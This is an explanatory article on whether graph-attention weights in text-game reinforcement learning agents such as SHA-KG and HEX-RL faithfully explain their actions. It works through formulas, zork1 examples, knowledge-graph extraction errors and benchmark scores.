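# Explaining reinforcement learning agents with stacked hierarchical graph attention

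## What a graph-attention explanation is

Graph attention is a computation in a neural network in which each node of a graph takes in information from its neighbours, giving some more weight than others. The network learns how to set these weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Some reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward) keep a graph of facts about their surroundings and run graph attention over it each time they choose an action. Each weight belongs to a named thing, such as a door or a key, so a researcher can turn the entries with the largest weights into a sentence and offer it as the reason for the action.

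*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) gives an example from *zork1*, a treasure hunt in which the player reads descriptions of places and types commands. At step 10 of a saved game, the paper's agent, HEX-RL (Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning), is up a tree beside a bird's nest containing a jewelled egg. The agent's command is "take egg", and the explanation given for it is "egg is interactable".

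The sentence is true and the agent's graph contains that fact, but that doesn't make it an explanation. The graph could hold the same fact about trees if the agent had opened the egg or thrown it, and the fact would fit those actions equally well. Peng and colleagues also give a rival explanation from attention over the text of the scene: "In the birds nest is a large egg encrusted with precious jewels." A person looking for treasure might find that a better reason because it mentions the jewels. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether the agent would have left the egg alone if the fact had been missing from its graph or had counted for less in the computation, which neither sentence shows.

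### The agent and its training

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts in an *environment*, which responds to each action with a new situation and a number called the *reward*. In a text game, the action is a command and the reward is the points it earns. Peng and colleagues estimate that a typical game has 200 command templates with up to two blanks each and a vocabulary of 700 words, which makes 200 × 700², or about 98 million, possible commands. The agent chooses among them using its *policy*, a rule that gives each command a probability based on the information the agent has at that moment.

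The *value* of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. HEX-RL discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so 5 points on the next move count in full, while 5 points ten moves later count as 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.7. The agent can't know the true value, so it estimates it. In the record of the egg, the game score is 5 and the value estimate is 5.7457, measured on the scale of whatever rewards the agent trained with.

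Text games are also *partially observable*, which means that the text on the screen doesn't describe the full state of the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the same egg. After "take egg", the game replies only "Taken", which leaves out where the player is and which rooms lie to the north. A stored record of earlier facts can help fill these gaps, and keeping that record is the first purpose of the graph in the paper's agent, SHA-KG (Stacked Hierarchical Attention with Knowledge Graphs).

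Both agents learn by an *actor-critic* method. One part of the network, the actor, supplies the policy, and another part, the critic, estimates the value. Training then compares how well an action turned out with what the critic had estimated. The difference is an estimate of the *advantage*, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

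where V(s) is the value of situation s under the policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose the critic put the scene in the tree at 3, and taking the egg turns out to be worth 5. The advantage is 2, so training makes "take egg" more probable in scenes like that one, and moves the critic's estimate up towards 5. A negative advantage would make the command less probable.

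Training adjusts the attention parameters along with all the others. Peng and colleagues list five terms in the quantity that training minimises. Two concern the command's template and its objects, two concern the critic's estimate and the actor's choice, and the last keeps the agent from settling on one route too early. None of them measures the quality of the explanation. Peng and colleagues infer that the attention weights reflect the parts of the graph the agent must focus on to maximise reward. That is a reasonable hope, but training pushes the whole network towards good play and doesn't require any single weight to be meaningful by itself.

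### From triples to attention weights

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as *triples* of subject, relation and object, such as "egg, is, interactable" or "tree, in, forest". The subjects and objects are nodes, and the relations are named edges between them. HEX-RL builds its graph from a language model's answers to questions about the game text, while SHA-KG uses an extraction tool and a few rules. Both divide the graph into *sub-graphs* that each hold one kind of fact, such as the objects the player carries. In HEX-RL the agent only selects a triple, and a fixed template turns it into English. Any triple of the form "object, is, attribute" becomes "object is attribute", as in "egg is interactable".

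The graph also limits which actions are possible. In both agents, a command can only mention objects already in the graph, so an agent whose graph lacks the egg cannot type "take egg". This restriction does not depend on the attention weights, so inspecting them will not reveal it.

*Attention* is a weighted average whose weights the network computes afresh for each input. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, worked out the version for graphs that both agents use, the *graph attention network* or GAT. Each node i starts with a list of numbers, hᵢ, that represents it. The network multiplies every node's list by the same learned matrix W, and then scores each neighbour j of node i:

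$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{a}^{T}\,[W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\right)$$

The sign ‖ joins the two lists end to end, **a** is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU leaves a positive number as it is and multiplies a negative one by 0.2. A softmax then turns the scores into *attention weights*, which are all positive and add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

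Here Nᵢ is the neighbourhood of node i, and it includes node i itself. Finally the node takes the weighted sum of its neighbourhood as its new representation, usually with a further nonlinear function σ on top:

$$h'_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

In this example, the egg is node i and has two neighbours, "nest" and "interactable". To keep the arithmetic simple, we use a single number for each node's list: 1 for the egg, 2 for the nest and 3 for "interactable". With W = 1, **a** = (0.5, 0.5) and σ left out, each score is half the egg's number plus half the neighbour's.

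| Node | Number | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Weight × number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| egg (itself) | 1 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.186 | 0.19 |
| nest | 2 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.307 | 0.61 |
| interactable | 3 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.506 | 1.52 |

The egg's new number is the sum of the last column, 2.32. Someone who wants an explanation would look at the column of weights and report "interactable", which has about half the total weight.

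The weight alone is an imperfect measure of a neighbour's contribution. In this example, "interactable" has 51% of the weight but supplies 65% of the new number (1.52 out of 2.32), because the sum multiplies each weight by the number the neighbour carries. The egg's own half-point appears in every score, so it doesn't affect which neighbour ranks first. If a bottle with the same two neighbours replaced the egg, "interactable" would still outrank "nest". This holds for the formula in general, because LeakyReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. A high rank may therefore reflect how the network treats "interactable" everywhere more than anything specific to the egg.

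The formula also omits the names of the relations. It includes whether an edge exists, but not whether that edge is labelled "is" or "in". Xu and colleagues divide their graph by relation type partly to restore this information.

Veličković and colleagues wrote only that analysing the attention weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", as it had in machine translation. Their benchmarks measured only how well the network classified nodes in citation networks and protein graphs. HEX-RL and SHA-KG stack further levels of attention on top of the GAT, and their explanations draw mainly on those upper levels.

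### Built-in and post-hoc, faithful and plausible

A *built-in explanation* comes from parts of the network that also produce the action, while a *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate procedure run afterwards. HEX-RL produces both. The sentence about the egg is a built-in explanation. The post-hoc explanation comes from a second program that goes through saved games and picks out the steps that mattered for the goal.

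The argument for built-in explanations is that the attention weight on a fact entered the sum that led to "take egg", whereas a separate procedure may give an explanation with no connection to that sum. But the attention explanation leaves out many other numbers that also entered the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and they name attention as a case where later work raised doubts. They want built-in explanations to face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reserves "intrinsic" for policies that people can interpret by design, such as sets of rules. This stricter definition would exclude attention agents, because a policy that runs through several layers of attention and two recurrent networks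 is hardly interpretable by design, even if the graph at its input is readable.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and what the tests should measure depends on this distinction. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's decision. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example of plausibility alone is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's outputs. It can learn to write very convincing explanations, but nothing ties them to the other model's computation.

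An agent that had memorised a route through *zork1* might type "take egg" at step 10 whatever its graph contained. Explaining that action with "egg is interactable" would be plausible but unfaithful. "Because it is step 10" would be a faithful explanation, though most people would find it a poor reason to pick up an egg. The example is invented, but such memorisation is at least conceivable in HEX-RL because the part of the network that reads the text carries a memory from one step to the next.

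An explanation can be useful without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. So neither people's ratings of an explanation nor their success at a task can establish that it is faithful.

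An explanation can also be true of the world without explaining why the agent acted as it did. Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, trained networks on grid mazes with built-in modules that answer questions, such as which squares the agent can reach. A network trained only on the questions marked the reachable squares almost perfectly (an overlap of 0.99 with the right answer) but earned a return of 0.31. One trained only to act earned 0.89, with an overlap of 0.72. These small deterministic mazes are much simpler than *zork1*, but the results show that a network can answer questions about the world accurately and act poorly, or act well with less accurate answers. "Egg is interactable" could therefore accurately report what an agent has learned about the world and still explain little about its choice of action.

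Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. This seems the right approach for graph attention, because an attention weight might be a good guide to the agent's decision when it picks up an object but a bad one when it walks north.

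### What the two agents were for

Attention is one of many methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action. Attention belongs mostly to the last group, where it accounts for 15 of the 32 works on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered for an action. Cheng and colleagues also class attention among methods that find the important features of an observation, and they object that such methods often explain low-level features and miss the higher-level decision. A knowledge graph partly answers this objection because its features are named facts rather than pixels, but a list of facts still doesn't explain why they favour one action over another.

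SHA-KG and HEX-RL use this method for different purposes. Xu and colleagues wanted an agent that plays better by reasoning over its graph, through what they call an "interpretable inference procedure", so their main evidence is the agent's score. Across 20 games, SHA-KG set a new best result in 8 and equalled the previous best in 7, with gains from large (308.0 against 207.9 in *detective*) to negligible (34.5 against 34 in *zork1*). For interpretability, they walk through one decision from *ztuu* and acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention explains anything when the input is text.

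Peng and colleagues made explanation a "first-class citizen" of HEX-RL's design. They argue that SHA-KG cannot identify the specific triple behind an action because it averages attention over large parts of the graph. This criticism is a little unfair, since Xu and colleagues do highlight the three nodes with the most attention in each sub-graph, though a node is only part of a triple. Peng and colleagues also had to show that explanation does not make the agent play worse. Over nine games, HEX-RL averaged 28.2% of the maximum score, compared with 27.2% for SHA-KG and 30.8% for Q\*BERT, which builds its graph in a similar way but lacks the hierarchical attention.

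## Building the graph of entities and relations

An explanation from SHA-KG or HEX-RL can only cite facts that are in the knowledge graph. Both agents build the graph as they play and update it after every command. Xu and colleagues write the update as

$$G_t = \mathrm{GraphUpdate}(G_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where Gₜ₋₁ is the graph from the previous step and oₜ is the new text. The text has four parts: the room description, the list of things the player carries, the game's reply to the last command, and the last command itself. The game doesn't print the first two after every command, so the program types "look" and "inventory" and then restores a saved copy of the game, which means that looking costs no turn.

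Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2018), in *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already built a graph during play and used it to narrow the possible actions. *Playing Text-Based Games with Common Sense* (2020) describes such a graph as the agent's "belief about the state of the world". "Belief" fits because the graph can be wrong and is always incomplete. In *Vejde*, by contrast, Nyberg and Johnson (2025) give their agent a ready-made database of facts and leave out the false ones. This loses no information as long as the agent can observe everything, since any missing fact must be false. In a text game, the graph looks the same whether a missing triple is false, concerns a room the player hasn't visited, or was overlooked during extraction.

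### Two ways to read a room

SHA-KG takes its method from an earlier agent, KG-A2C, which Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020), in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, introduced. The main tool is OpenIE (Open Information Extraction), a Stanford program that pulls subjects, relations and objects out of sentences. From a sentence about a path winding through a forest, it produces "path, winding through, forest". OpenIE wasn't designed for the semi-structured text of these games, so Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht added two rules:

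- **Objects.** The program picks out nouns and adjectives, tries the command "examine" on each, and keeps the words that the game accepts. It links carried objects to a node named "you" and the rest to the current room.
- **Rooms.** When the player walks from one room to another, the program links the two. Going down from the kitchen to the cellar adds "kitchen, down, cellar".

HEX-RL follows Q\*BERT, which treats graph building as question answering (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020, *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*). At each step, the language model ALBERT answers a fixed set of questions about the text, such as "What is my current location?" and "What am I carrying?", and then questions about each object's attributes. The answers become entities in the graph, linked by relations that depend on the question. Links between rooms still come from the player's movements.

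ALBERT had already learned to answer questions about ordinary passages. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained it further on JerichoQA, a set of 221,453 questions and answers about text games. They took the correct answers from the games' internal records, which the agent cannot consult during play, and excluded the test games from the training data.

The logs for SHA-KG and Q\*BERT both begin with the opening scene of *zork1*. The description places the player "in an open field west of a white house, with a boarded front door" and mentions a small mailbox. The two methods turn it into these triples:

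| Kind of fact | OpenIE and rules (SHA-KG) | Questions to ALBERT (Q\*BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the player is | At least ten triples, including "you, in, open field", "you, in, west of white house" and "you, in, west with front door" | "you, in, west" |
| Objects in the scene | "door", "house", "mailbox" and "all", each "in, west of white house with boarded front door" | "door, in, west" and "mailbox, in, west" |
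| Exits | "West of House, has, exit to west" | None |
| Attributes | None | "door", "mailbox" and "west", each "is, animate" |

Question answering gives a much tidier graph, but it omits the house, and its attributes are nearly useless. In all five steps of the log, every object is labeled "animate", including the windows, the path and the kitchen table. ALBERT may have learned this from its training data, since the sample entry from JerichoQA labels a sheet of paper "legible, animate". An attribute that every object has can't explain why the agent chose one object over another. HEX-RL's "egg is interactable" may have the same weakness. In Peng and colleagues' example step-by-step explanations, "interactable" is the only attribute, and it applies to the egg, a tree, a bottle and a key.

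Ammanabrolu and colleagues also found that ALBERT's answers exactly matched the correct ones 40% of the time for *zork1*, 64% for *pentari* (the best of nine games) and 8% for *deephome* (the worst). The score for *zork1* is still only 45% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for overlapping words. HEX-RL uses the same dataset and nearly the same settings, so its graphs probably contain errors at a similar rate.

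Some triples may not come from the scene. *Playing Text-Based Games with Common Sense* suggests that ALBERT links the text to wider knowledge from its original training. If this hypothesis is right, an explanation could include something that is usually true of mailboxes but that nobody has observed about the one in the scene.

### Dividing the graph

The SHA-KG and HEX-RL agents each divide their triples among four sub-graphs. They first apply attention to the pieces of text, then use a second level of attention to weigh the sub-graphs against each other. SHA-KG's sub-graphs hold the links between visited rooms, the objects in the current room, the objects the player carries, and all facts with no connection to "you". The sub-graphs for room objects and carried objects contain only present information, while the other two also keep what the agent learned earlier. HEX-RL's sub-graphs hold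 the attributes of objects, the objects the player carries, the objects in the room, and other information such as location.

The agents also differ in how the sub-graphs relate to the full graph. In SHA-KG, the four sub-graphs together make up the full graph. In HEX-RL, as Peng and colleagues describe it, the sub-graphs contain only what the agent extracted from the current state of the game, while the full graph keeps everything since the start. HEX-RL uses both to choose an action but takes its explanation from the sub-graphs alone. If the agent saw a lamp ten moves ago and now walks back towards it, the lamp can influence that decision through the full graph but cannot appear in the explanation.

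Xu and colleagues tested SHA-KG's division of the graph into sub-graphs by training three variants. The first merged the sub-graph of objects in the room with the sub-graph of objects the player carries. The second merged the facts unconnected to "you" into both of those sub-graphs, which mixed old information with new. The third removed all historical information. The effect of each change depended on the game, and the first two variants behaved differently from each other in *zork1* and *zork3*. They concluded that no single kind of distinction contributed most in every game.

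Xu and colleagues chose the sub-graph categories by hand, and this choice affects the explanations. If SHA-KG gives most of its attention to "objects in the current room", that is partly because they defined a sub-graph for those objects. With a different division, the agent might play some games just as well but explain the same move differently.

### From the graph to a command

Both agents build a command from a *template*, such as "take ___" or "put ___ in ___", by filling the blanks with words. Many templates group several verbs with the same effect, such as "carry", "hold" and "take". Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht keep the verb that people use most often in recorded games, so that the agent's commands are easier to understand. One recurrent network picks the template, and another then fills the blanks one at a time, taking into account the words already chosen.

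Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht call the restriction to objects already in the graph the *graph mask*. At step t, the permitted words are

$$m_t = \{\,o : o \in G_t \ \text{and}\ o \in V\,\}$$

where V is the game's vocabulary. A word must be in both the graph and the vocabulary, so a node such as "west of white house with boarded front door" can receive attention but can never appear in a command.

The mask can greatly change which object the agent chooses. KG-A2C's transcript of *zork1* lists the most probable objects at each step, and in the opening scene they are "window" with a probability of 0.70 and "small" with 0.30. No window has appeared in the text yet, so these seem to be the probabilities before the mask applies. If the mask then removes "window", the probability of "small" rises to nearly 1, and any command that needs an object will almost certainly be about the small mailbox. An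 explanation based on the attention weights would then omit the mask, which decided the object.

The graph also affects the agent during training. One of the five training terms rewards the network for choosing valid objects, and an object counts as valid if it is in the graph. Extraction errors can therefore affect the policy as well as the facts available at a given step.

The mask is based on the assumption that a player can't usefully mention something the agent has never recorded. To allow for exceptions, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht add random vocabulary words to the mask with a set probability. They compared KG-A2C with and without the mask on 28 games and reported that the mask helped in 10 and hurt in 6, although the scores they list give 9 and 7. The mask hurt most in *deephome*, where the agent scored 1 point with it and 29.2 without it.

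They also removed the graph attention, the mask, or both in *zork1*. All the versions ended at about 34 points, though those that kept at least one learned slightly faster. KG-A2C has no stacked attention, so the result may not hold for SHA-KG or HEX-RL. But it shows that an agent can reach that score without using a graph, which is a reason to be cautious when an explanation credits a move to a fact in the graph.

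### Duplicate, false and missing triples

The ten or more location triples in SHA-KG's log all describe one place, but the attention network treats "open field" and "west of white house" as separate nodes. Suppose "you" has two neighbours, a location and a lamp, with equal scores. If we ignore the weight that "you" gives itself, each neighbour gets 0.5. With ten copies of the location, all scored the same as the lamp, each of the eleven neighbours gets 1/11, or about 0.09. The location's total share rises to 91%, but if the lamp's score were slightly higher, the lamp would rank first. Xu and colleagues highlight the three nodes with the most attention in each sub-graph, so duplicates could fill all three places or drop out of the list.

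Other triples are false. When the player in SHA-KG's log walks west from the house into the forest, the program correctly links the two places, but it then keeps linking each new room to the house as the player moves on through the forest. At step 4 it repeats a "south of" link even though fallen trees had kept the player from moving. At least two different rooms named "Forest" also share a single node. An explanation that drew on this part of the graph would be easy to read but would give wrong directions.

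Q\*BERT's log has a similar error. The agent opens the small window behind the house, but the graph gains "windows, is, open", which applies the change to the boarded windows on the north side. Similarly, HEX-RL explains "open bottle" partly with "I have bottle", although the room description places the bottle on the kitchen table. Peng and colleagues list this among the examples where the graph explanation did better than the one it was compared with.

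Missing triples are harder to notice. When Q\*BERT's agent enters the kitchen, the text mentions a table, a brown sack and a bottle of water, but the agent adds only the table to its graph. Until it adds the bottle, the mask normally blocks any command that mentions the bottle, and no explanation can show that this is because the bottle is missing from the graph.

Peng and colleagues name two main causes of unsatisfactory explanations from HEX-RL. Either the agent doesn't extract the relevant kind of fact, or the extraction model makes a mistake. One of their failed examples comes from *balances*, a game about collecting spells. The player stands in grassland near a hut, and the text mentions a faint path to the north. The agent types "go north", and the explanation is "I am in the near Hut now."

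The text contains a good reason for the move, but HEX-RL has no obvious place to store it. If it follows Q\*BERT's rule, it links two rooms only after the player has walked between them, so on a first trip north the graph can't yet contain what lies there. SHA-KG's log does include exits, such as "Forest Path, has, exit to north", and a triple like that would have made a better explanation here. Attention can't make up for a missing triple, because its weights always add up to 1 and some other triple will get the highest weight.

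## Computing the stacked attention

At every step, SHA-KG has a game score, four pieces of text and a graph whose size changes, but the networks that choose the command need an input of fixed size. The stacked attention reduces the score, text and graph to a list of 50 numbers, the *state vector*, which those networks and the critic use.

Xu and colleagues took the idea of stacked attention from systems that answer questions about pictures, which use the question to weight regions of the picture. In SHA-KG, the full graph and the score replace the question, and the pieces of text replace the regions. The weighted text then becomes part of a new query, which weights the sub-graphs. Xu and colleagues call the text level "high" and the sub-graph level "low".

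### Weighting the text

Suppose SHA-KG is playing *zork1* and has just climbed the tree to the nest. It runs a GAT over the full graph, and a linear layer (multiplication by a learned matrix, plus a learned constant) reduces the output to one list of numbers, v with the subscript "KG,full". It also writes the game score in binary digits, which gives another list, v with the subscript "score". The network joins the two lists end to end and applies a further linear layer:

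$$q_{\text{high}} = W_{\text{Init}}\,[v_{\text{KG,full}} \,\|\, v_{\text{score}}] + b_{\text{Init}}$$

The result is the query vector for the text and has 100 numbers. It summarises the agent's whole record, including rooms the agent left long ago.

Four recurrent networks then read one piece of text each, and each network produces 100 numbers. The four lists form the columns of a table, v with the subscript "text", and each column is a *channel*. The network scores the channels against the query as follows:

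$$h_{\text{high}} = \tanh\big(W_{I}\, v_{\text{text}} \oplus (W_{Q}\, q_{\text{high}} + b_{Q})\big)$$

$$\alpha_{\text{high}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{A}\, h_{\text{high}} + b_{A})$$

The sign ⊕ means that the network adds the transformed query to every column of the transformed text. The tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, the matrix W with the subscript A mixes the numbers within each column into scores, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. The output has the same shape as the table of text, so each piece of text has 100 weights. The network multiplies the text by these weights and adds the result to the query:

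$$q_{\text{low}} = q_{\text{high}} + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_{\text{high},i} \odot v_{\text{text},i}$$

The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists position by position. Xu and colleagues call this a dot product, but a dot product would give a single number, and the sum requires a list of 100 numbers. The new query combines the full graph, the score and the text. If the weights are higher for the room description, the passage about the nest and the egg will usually add more to the query than "You are empty-handed".

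### Weighting the sub-graphs

A separate GAT encodes each of the four sub-graphs as a list of 50 numbers. These lists form the columns of another table, v with the subscript "KG", and a linear layer shortens the query to 50 numbers to match. The calculation then has the same form as before, with its own learned matrices:

$$h_{\text{low}} = \tanh\big(W'_{I}\, v_{\text{KG}} \oplus (W'_{Q}\, q_{\text{low}} + b'_{Q})\big)$$

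$$\alpha_{\text{low}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W'_{A}\, h_{\text{low}} + b'_{A})$$

$$v_t = q_{\text{low}} + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_{\text{low},i} \odot v_{\text{KG},i}$$

Here vₜ is the state vector. A small example with invented numbers illustrates the last line, using two positions instead of 50 and two sub-graphs instead of four. The query is (2.0, 1.0). The sub-graph of objects in the room is (1.0, 0.2), with weights (0.7, 0.5), and the sub-graph of carried objects is (0.4, 0.6), with weights (0.3, 0.5).

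| Position | Query | Room: weight × number | Carried: weight × number | State vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 1.40 |

The room's average weight is 0.6 and the carried objects' is 0.4, so an explanation would probably name the room. That is fair for position 1, but at position 2 the weights are equal, and the carried objects contribute three times as much as the room because the number their weight multiplies is larger. The query itself supplies about 71% of both final numbers without passing through the sub-graph weights.

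### Why each channel has many weights

A simpler design would give each channel a single weight. With 0.6 for the room and 0.4 for the carried objects, the state vector in the example would be (2.76, 1.36). A single weight can only make a whole channel count for more or less, whereas a separate weight for each number lets the network take the first number mainly from the room and draw on both sub-graphs for the second. Xu and colleagues wanted this finer control, so SHA-KG has 400 weights at the text level and 200 at the sub-graph level for every command.

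The drawback is that the weights are hard to interpret. Nobody chooses what position 37 represents, and any meaning it acquires in training has no name. A weight of 0.7 at that position measures how much of this unnamed feature comes from the room. An aggregation rule has to combine 50 such weights into one figure before anyone can say that the agent "focused on the room".

The published formula also doesn't specify which weights the softmax normalizes to sum to 1. They could be the four weights at one position, as in the worked example, or the 100 weights within one channel. In the second case, every channel would have the same total weight, so no piece of text could outweigh another overall.

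The game logs that Xu and colleagues published with the paper point clearly to the four weights at one position. For each step, the logs give several summaries of the weights. One of them takes the average weight in each channel and then applies a further softmax to the four averages. If the 100 weights within a channel added up to 1, every average would be 0.01, and this summary would read 0.25 four times. In the opening scene of *zork1* it reads as follows:

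| Piece of text | Figure in the log | Average weight behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Room description | 0.320 | 0.51 |
| Things the player carries | 0.205 | 0.07 |
| The game's reply | 0.267 | 0.33 |
| Last command | 0.208 | 0.08 |

The right-hand column comes from undoing the further softmax, assuming that the four weights at each position add up to 1. The results are sensible because the description and the reply contain nearly all the information in that scene, while the player carries nothing and the last command was "look".

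The same logs are much less encouraging at the sub-graph level. In the first five steps of *zork1*, every summary for every sub-graph lies between 0.246 and 0.255. One of these summaries adds up all 50 weights in a channel before the further softmax, which would magnify even a slight preference that held across positions. Its four values are still almost equal, so the average weights of the four sub-graphs must differ by less than 0.001. The sub-graph of carried objects gets about a quarter of the attention even though the player carries nothing in these steps.

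With equal weights, the sub-graph level averages its four inputs. The contents of the sub-graphs can still affect the command, but ranking them by weight does not help explain it. These weights come from a few steps of one game, in which the agent wanders through the forest without scoring, and they may differ more when there is something to pick up. Even so, a statement that one sub-graph "had the most attention" should include how much larger its weight was.

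### What HEX-RL changes

HEX-RL keeps the two levels and the formulas almost unchanged. Peng and colleagues leave the score out of the starting query, so the query for the text is the encoded full graph alone, gₜ. They call the text level "LSTM attention" and the sub-graph level "hierarchical graph attention". The state vector again adds the weighted sub-graphs to the query:

$$v_t = q_t + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_{\text{Hierarchical},i} \odot g'_{t,i}$$

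where qₜ combines the full graph with the weighted text and g′ₜ,ᵢ is the encoded form of sub-graph i. The larger differences lie in what enters the formulas, including the text encoder's memory of earlier steps. During training, the program randomly drops parts of the graph and of the mask, which Peng and colleagues intend as encouragement for the network to learn a sparse representation.

They also trained a version with an extra reward for exploration. At each step, this reward depends on the number of facts that are new to the graph:

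$$r_{\text{IM}_t} = \Delta(\mathrm{KG}_{\text{global}} - \mathrm{KG}_t)$$

The global graph is the set of all edges the agent has ever recorded, and the minus sign denotes set difference. A discovery that earns no points in the game, such as a new room, can therefore still earn a reward in training. The graph thus affects what the agent is trained to pursue, as well as the information it has about the game.

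Because gₜ is the query for the text, the graph influences HEX-RL's text weights too. Peng and colleagues present their text explanations as coming from a baseline without a knowledge graph, but their formula for the text weights includes gₜ. If they computed the baseline with that formula, the sentence about the jewelled egg depended partly on the graph.

A harder problem is that the formulas don't match the passage on explanations. In the formulas, the table of sub-graph weights has one row for each position in a vector, but in that passage it has one row for each *node* of a sub-graph, so that a high weight can point to "egg". Peng and colleagues don't show how to get from positions to nodes. Before the sub-graph weights are applied, a GAT has already combined all the nodes of a sub-graph into one vector, and a position in that vector doesn't belong to any single node.

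### Why GAT rankings ignore the node

The GATs underneath the stacked levels do have a weight for each pair of neighbouring nodes, but these weights are a limited guide to the importance of "egg" or "interactable". Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that every GAT layer ranks neighbours in the same order whichever node it is updating, which is the limit seen earlier with the egg and the bottle.

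The proof takes a few lines. The learned vector **a** in the scoring formula multiplies two lists joined end to end, so it splits into a part **a**₁ for node i and a part **a**₂ for its neighbour j:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}_1^{T} W h_i + \mathbf{a}_2^{T} W h_j\big)$$

The first term is the same for all of node i's neighbours, like the egg's half-point in the earlier example, so only the second term determines their order. Brody and colleagues call this *static* attention. In *dynamic* attention, any neighbour can rank highest for any node.

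Node i can still change how much the weights differ. In the earlier example, if we leave out the weight a node gives itself, the egg gives "nest" (number 2) a weight of 0.38 and "interactable" (number 3) a weight of 0.62. If a node with the number −10 replaces the egg, the scores are −4 and −3.5, which LeakyReLU shrinks to −0.8 and −0.7. The weights become 0.48 and 0.52, so "interactable" still gets the larger weight, but by a smaller margin.

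GATs often run several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. The proof applies to each head separately, so different heads may give the most weight to different nodes, but the node each head weights most is fixed.

The proof covers one set of node representations at a time, so the order can change when they change. But if a node starts every step with the same representation, its score in the first layer stays the same throughout the game. The code that Xu and colleagues released includes a predefined list of entities, which is at least consistent with fixed starting representations.

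Brody and colleagues' repair, GATv2, uses the same ingredients in a different order:

$$e_{ij} = \mathbf{a}^{T}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W\,[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big)$$

The original formula applies W and **a** consecutively, so they are equivalent to a single linear step. GATv2 prevents this by applying the nonlinear function between them.

For example, suppose W produces the two numbers hⱼ − hᵢ and hᵢ − hⱼ, and **a** is (−1, −1). The score is then −0.8 times the distance between the two nodes' numbers, so the closest neighbour ranks first. For an egg with the number 1, "nest" ranks first because it scores −0.8 and "interactable" scores −1.6. For a bottle with the number 4, the scores are swapped and "interactable" ranks first. In the original GAT, no choice of W and **a** can reverse the ranking between the egg and the bottle.

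To test this limit, Brody and colleagues designed a lookup task. Half of the nodes in a graph have a letter and a number, the other half have only a letter, and the network must find each missing number by matching letters. The pairing of letters and numbers changes from graph to graph. A fixed ranking can't solve the task because every node with a missing number needs a different neighbour. A GAT with one head failed to learn even the training examples at any graph size. With eight heads, it learned the training examples but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both with a single head, even with 100 different letters.

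GATv2 also outperformed GAT on 12 established benchmarks and was more robust when the researchers added false edges to a graph. This robustness matters for agents that extract their own graphs, because false triples are false edges. But these results measure accuracy, and a network whose rankings can vary from node to node may still have weights that explain its output badly.

The stacked levels in SHA-KG and HEX-RL don't share GAT's limit. Their scoring formula has a tanh between the learned matrices, much as GATv2 has a LeakyReLU. Without the tanh, the query would add the same amount to every channel's score at a given position, and the softmax would cancel it out. With the tanh, the query can change the ranking, so the room can score highest in one scene and the carried objects in another. The weights on whole pieces of text and whole sub-graphs can therefore adapt to the situation, while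 the weights on individual nodes come from the more rigid layer below.

### Game scores from 2020 to 2022

SHA-KG got the best result in eight of 20 games and tied in seven. For these results, Xu and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, for a million steps, on 32 copies of the game in parallel. An episode ended when the game was over or after 100 valid commands (those that don't get a reply such as "Nothing happens"). The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training and over five runs. The table gives a selection, with the best score among three other agents, NAIL, DRRN and TDQN, in the fourth column.

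| Game | KG-A2C | SHA-KG | Best of the other three | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *detective* | 207.9 | 308.0 | 197.8 | 360 |
| *sorcerer* | 5.8 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 400 |
| *ztuu* | 9.2 | 25.2 | 21.6 | 100 |
| *zork1* | 34 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 350 |
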